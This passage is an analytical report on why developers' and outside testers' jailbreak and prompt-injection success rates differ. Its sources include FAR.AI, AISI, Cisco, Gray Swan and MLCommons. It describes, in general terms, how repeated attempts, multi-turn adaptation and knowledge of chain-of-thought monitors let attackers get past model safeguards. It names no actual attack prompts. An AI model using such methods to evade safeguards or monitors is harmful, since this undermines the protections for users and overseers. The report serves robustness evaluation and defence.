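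Without a jailbreak, none of the models answered any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose. With a jailbreak, these requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. One would expect a model that reasons well about safety to use such an obvious clue. Gleave's charitable explanation was that developers see little point in training models to do this, because an attacker can leave the purpose out. He also thought they might have missed an easy improvement.

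How a developer uses reasoning may still matter a great deal. Gleave said that even a jailbroken model tends to reveal in its chain of thought what it is about to do, so a monitor that reads the chain can stop the answer. If he could choose only one defence, he would have the model reason and use a monitor to check the transcript. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, as in deliberative alignment, partly because this makes the chain easier for the monitor to interpret. On this view, reasoning protects a product both by letting a monitor catch harmful answers and by improving the model's decisions. Outsiders can't measure these effects separately while developers hide the chain and don't say which layer stopped an attack.

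### Investment in layered safeguards

FAR.AI attributes the spread to the more than a year that Anthropic and OpenAI had spent improving several layers of safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI a layered system with ChatGPT agent that July. The two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, so the result did not depend on last-minute changes to the newest models.

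The contrast between domains is stronger evidence, because it compares each model with itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 used the same reasoning setting for biology and explosives, but they withstood every attack only in biology. Davies had drawn the same conclusion from a similar contrast in AISI's tests. Gleave said that companies had started with biology because their voluntary commitments emphasised it, and that safeguards take about a year to be ready for use.

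He gave another reason that has less to do with investment. He thinks the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge also has industrial uses. Attack code can closely resemble ordinary software, so a cyber filter as broad as those for biology would obstruct paying customers. Google and xAI might therefore find the remaining domains harder to protect even with the same effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 passed in those domains too, so the difficulty can be overcome, at least against static attacks.

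FAR.AI's evidence for layered defenses is still indirect. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of investment in filters from that of differences in the models' training, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results in chemistry show that approaches other than blocking requests at the outset can also be effective. A developer could test this directly by running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the same model with its filters on and off, and at several levels of reasoning. Outside testers can do part of this with open-weight models. FAR.AI left those out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, but Gleave said his team had never needed more than a few hours to break one.

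## Why developers' and outside figures differ

In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of their tests before its release. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI replayed a fixed collection of attacks, while AISI's experts wrote new ones and knew a good deal about the safeguards. Most disagreements since o1 have similar explanations. Testers choose different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts, and count and grade the results differently. They may also test different versions, settings or layers of a product, and they vary in skill and motive.

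### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The gpt-oss models are the clearest example of how much the choice of attacks matters. gpt-oss-20b responded safely to at least 96% of known jailbreaks in every category of OpenAI's test, but an attack that outsiders designed around its style of reasoning succeeded on about 85% of requests. Anyone can download the weights, so a difference between the tested and released versions can't explain the gap. The outsiders also allowed several tries at each request, which may explain part of it.

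Cisco's 2026 study compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on a larger scale, using 15 closed models from five developers. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models need them. It sent each model 2,006 single-message attacks and made an average of 466 multi-turn attacks per model, in which the attacker could adapt from one message to the next. It tested the models without the system prompts and filters of finished products.

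| Model | Success of single messages | Success of multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The attack success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between single messages and multi-turn attacks for eight of the 15 models, and the ranking changed too. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate on single messages and the lowest on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost level on single messages, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Cisco's commercial interest might have raised the rates overall, but it wouldn't explain why some models'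 rates rose on multi-turn attacks while others' fell.

The gaps between the two tests show how much a change of test can move the success rate, but they don't isolate the benefit of adapting, because the tests also differ in other ways. A conversation gives the attacker several chances, and ten independent single messages would be enough to raise GPT-5.4's rate from 2.74% to about 24%. Cisco also deliberately included single messages with high success rates, which may be why the Nova models did worse on single messages. And it sorted the requests in the two tests into different categories, so the subject matter may have differed.

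### Repeated attempts

A small success rate *p* per attempt can become a large one for a persistent attacker, because the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In Gray Swan's first results from the spring 2025 agent contest, attacks on o1 succeeded in 2.56% of chats. At that rate, an attacker has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 93% chance in 100. The table also applies the formula to the lowest and highest rates in the prompt-injection contest published in March 2026.

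| Model | One try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| o1 | 2.56% | 23% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The same contest could lead one person to conclude that o1 resists more than 97% of attempts and another to conclude that almost anyone who keeps trying will break it.

Real attempts are not independent. Some targets are much harder than others, and a target that has resisted one attempt is more likely to be a hard one, so the next attempt on it has a below-average chance of success. Suppose attacks on half of the targets succeed 5% of the time and attacks on the other half 0.1% of the time. The average is 2.55%, close to o1's rate, and the formula predicts success on about 92% of the targets after 100 tries at each, but the attacker would succeed on only about 54%. People also repeat near-copies of a failed attack, which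 tend to fail for the same reason. Both effects make the formula overstate the attacker's chances.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure may do better next time. In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate. Successes against several models came faster at times, possibly because participants reused a method that had worked.

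Differences in difficulty seem to have mattered more than learning for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in that contest. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 target behaviours. If they had spread their attempts evenly, with a 0.5% chance of success each, they would have achieved about 30 of the behaviours according to the formula, but they achieved 13.

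Differences in difficulty between targets can also distort the success rate per chat. In the spring 2025 contest, participants could score only once per behaviour on each model, so they had reason to leave easy targets after one success and use more chats on hard ones. An attacker needs an average of 20 chats to succeed on a target with a 5% success rate and 1,000 on one with a 0.1% rate. Together, that is two successes in 1,020 chats, or 0.2%, although the average rate for the two targets is 2.55%. A contest can therefore make a model look more robust than it is on a typical target.

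Repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plainly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model, and none of three graders counted any of its answers as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, a grader using StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because grading 100 answers per request gives the grader more chances to mark a harmless one as harmful.

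The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In the same study, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a story by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both to five responses per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also changed how the rewriting attack searched at the same time, which may explain part of the reversal.

Because the formula is so unreliable, rates measured at several attempt budgets are much more useful than a single rate. Anthropic's recent system cards report such rates for some prompt-injection tests, with budgets of up to 200 attempts.

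### What testers count as one attack

Gray Swan's contest on harmful assistance is the clearest example of a ranking that depends on how successful attacks are counted. GPT-4o ranked last of five models by total successful attacks but second by successful attacks per chat.

Denominators can also vary within a single publication. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but its breakdown by type of attack gives an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because the breakdown uses a smaller denominator. The mix of attacks also affects the overall rate, since indirect injections in the paper succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

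Cisco counted an average of 4.8 attacks per multi-turn conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher than its published rates.

### How harmful an answer must be

In the o1 arena test, OpenAI counted a response about violence or self-harm as a successful jailbreak only if it scored at least 0.8 on the company's moderation system. The outside testers who attacked gpt-oss-20b counted any response that gave non-trivial harmful information. Many answers would count as jailbreaks under only one of these standards.

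*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, describes a stricter rule than either. Testers had to find one strategy that worked on eight harmful requests. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. This rule suits a developer worried about serious help with weapons, but it would not count an answer that gives a criminal one useful fact.

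Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe three definitions of success in published research: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to answer, or it fulfils the harmful purpose. When they tried to reproduce published attacks for their benchmark, they couldn't always match the reported success rates, which they blamed partly on the lack of a standard definition. Some of the attacks were also several years old, and newer models may resist them better.

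A strict threshold usually lowers the attack success rate, but it can count against a newer model that gives more detailed answers. OpenAI thought this had happened to o1.

### Grading errors and policy mismatch

When OpenAI ran StrongREJECT on Anthropic's models in 2025, its autograder marked some polite refusals as failures, which made Claude look less robust compared with o3. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that shows how such errors affect a result. If *a* is the true attack success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

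*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

FAR.AI's grader missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. With those error rates, a model with a true success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 3.0%, and a model with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 39%. For a model that almost always refuses, most of the recorded jailbreaks may be grading errors. The grader can therefore overstate the success rate for robust models and understate it for vulnerable ones.

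A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still skew the comparison between them. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both models, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The researchers also cite a study in which changing the grader reversed the ranking of two Claude models. A rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based grader gave 64% and 36%.

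A grader's criteria, even when applied correctly, can also differ from the developer's view of what the model should refuse, as in OpenAI's study of reasoning effort. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a published benchmark of requests that supposedly violated companies' policies. They thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

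### Versions, thinking and safeguards

AISI attacked prototype versions of GPT-5's safeguards and found a bypass, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the system card. AISI's result may therefore not describe the product people used a month later. Developers' figures have the same problem when they come from an earlier version, and developers can change a product again without renaming it.

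Switching thinking on or off can make a much larger difference. In Anthropic's StrongREJECT test, switching it on reduced Claude Opus 4's failure rate from 18.21% to 2.24%. The organisers of the 2026 prompt-injection contest switched thinking off for ten of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so their results may understate how robust those ten models are with thinking on.

How much reasoning reduces jailbreaks depends on the type of attack. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning lowered the success rate of single-message attacks by about 30%, from 34.15% to 23.98%, and that of multi-turn attacks by about 51%, from 88.30% to 43.47%. A developer that tested only single messages would have missed most of the benefit.

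Testers may also evaluate mainly the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 exchange, or the whole system, as FAR.AI did with Claude Fable 5. A perfect score for a whole system may be due more to its filters than to the model's training.

With AI agents, the system also includes the software that connects the model to its tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect prompt injections succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in one such program and 12.5% in another. For GPT-5.2 the rates were 66.2% and 65.0%, so the model mattered far more than the program.

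In the same tests, gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 30.9%, less than half GPT-5.2's. The researchers attributed this to gpt-oss-120b's limited context, which made it miss some of the injected text. A model that overlooks an attack gets the same score as one that recognises and rejects it, but may lose this protection as it becomes more capable.

### Attackers' skill and incentives

Attackers' knowledge of the safeguards can matter as much as their skill. AISI, which could read the monitors' chains of thought, got past all of GPT-5's biology safeguards, while FAR.AI, with ordinary developer access, found only a possible bypass.

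Contests attract people whose motives differ from those of criminals. After the spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan reported that 161 participants had won cash prizes and that the ten best had also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. The contest awarded prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first. This encouraged participants to break many models quickly, whereas a criminal may care about one request and one model, and may be willing to spend weeks on it.

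Participants in the 2026 contest also knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

### Which way the errors run

Some of these causes tend to make developers' figures too favourable, and others can make outsiders' figures too alarming. The table shows which way each cause usually skews the figures.

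| Part of the test | How a developer can overstate robustness | How an outsider can understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Replays known jailbreaks that training may have covered | Replays only attacks that have already worked |
| Attempts | Reports an average over single tries | Reports the best of many tries as if it were one |
| Grading | Counts only severe violations of its own policy | Counts every answer that isn't a refusal |
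| System | Credits the model with the work of its filters | Tests without filters that the product has |
| Publication | Chooses which tests and older models to include | Publishes striking successes and leaves out failures |

Selecting attacks that have already worked can greatly raise the measured success rate. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of contest chats, but in 45% of cases when the organisers replayed a set of successful attacks from the contest.

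Lenient grading can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models. The average success rate was 68.3% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 26.8% under StrongREJECT's criteria.

Researchers who invent an attack also have a reason to make it look effective, since a high success rate attracts attention. Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of that success might come from repetition. They gave a Llama 2 model 160 plain requests 50 times each, with its answers set to be more random, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had achieved 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point difference isn't precise, but the jailbreak method may have added little beyond the effect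 of repeated tries.

Reporting only an attack's best result can also hide some of the risk. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that other versions of an attack can succeed on requests that the best version fails on. A developer that fixes only the weakness the best version exploits may leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

Developers sometimes test in ways that make their models look less robust. OpenAI's goodness@0.1 is a demanding measure, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to facing an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. Testing a model without its filters also makes the finished product look weaker than it is. Readers can allow for a lenient grader or a selected set of attacks if the report describes it. The bias from unpublished tests is harder to correct because readers don't know the results exist.

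### What a comparable report would state

Readers could compare a developer's figure with an outsider's much more easily if both reports gave the following information:

- the exact version of the model, its thinking setting and the filters in use
- where the attacks came from, whether testers could revise them, and whether the developer had trained the model on similar ones
- success rates for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100
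- the raw counts of attempts, submissions and target requests, so that readers can calculate other rates
- the definition of success, and the grader's error rates on that model's answers
- the attackers' number, experience, hours, payment and knowledge of the safeguards
- how often the same system refuses harmless requests

Several proposals from 2026 cover parts of this list. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test is meant to measure, comparing only rates that measure the same thing, checking that the requests are harmful, and reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add that tests should use equal numbers of responses and report cumulative failure rates over repeated attempts. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators covers the effort behind a result, but OpenAI's own system cards don't have to follow it.

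Cisco's proposals focus more on decisions about releasing or deploying a model. It suggests publishing success rates for each of five multi-turn strategies with every new model. Organisations would hold back a model if its resistance to the most successful types of attack, or on the weakest subjects, got worse by more than three percentage points. They would also review any model whose single-message and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. More than half of the models in Cisco's study would need a review under that rule.

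According to Cisco, the risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST and the European Union's AI Act both call for adversarial or robustness testing, but neither specifies whether testers should use single messages or conversations, or how they should break down the results. The relevant provisions of the AI Act take effect in December 2027.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark*, published in October 2026, goes further than these proposals because it is a working test with a public scoring standard. MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared benchmarks, and the researchers include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They put 264 harmful requests to each model, first in plain form and then under known jailbreaks. A grader scores each response from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again for how much practical help it gives.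 For most subjects, a score of 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. The main result is

resilience gap = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack

Comparing unsafe responses with and without jailbreaks separates the effect of the jailbreaks from a model's general willingness to answer harmful requests. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, an increase of 7.57 points. The increase for gpt-oss-120b was only 3.3 points, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the model resists known jailbreaks.

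Three models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or whether the grader had misread the answers.

The grader is the benchmark's main weakness. On 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second error rate must be lower across the whole benchmark, because the grader flagged only 18.65% of all responses as unsafe. The labelled set probably contained a higher share of ambiguous answers. Even so, errors of this size make small differences between models unreliable.

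The benchmark is also static and tests only single messages. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. The first version leaves out closed models, partly because their developers' terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. MLCommons plans to add these models later.
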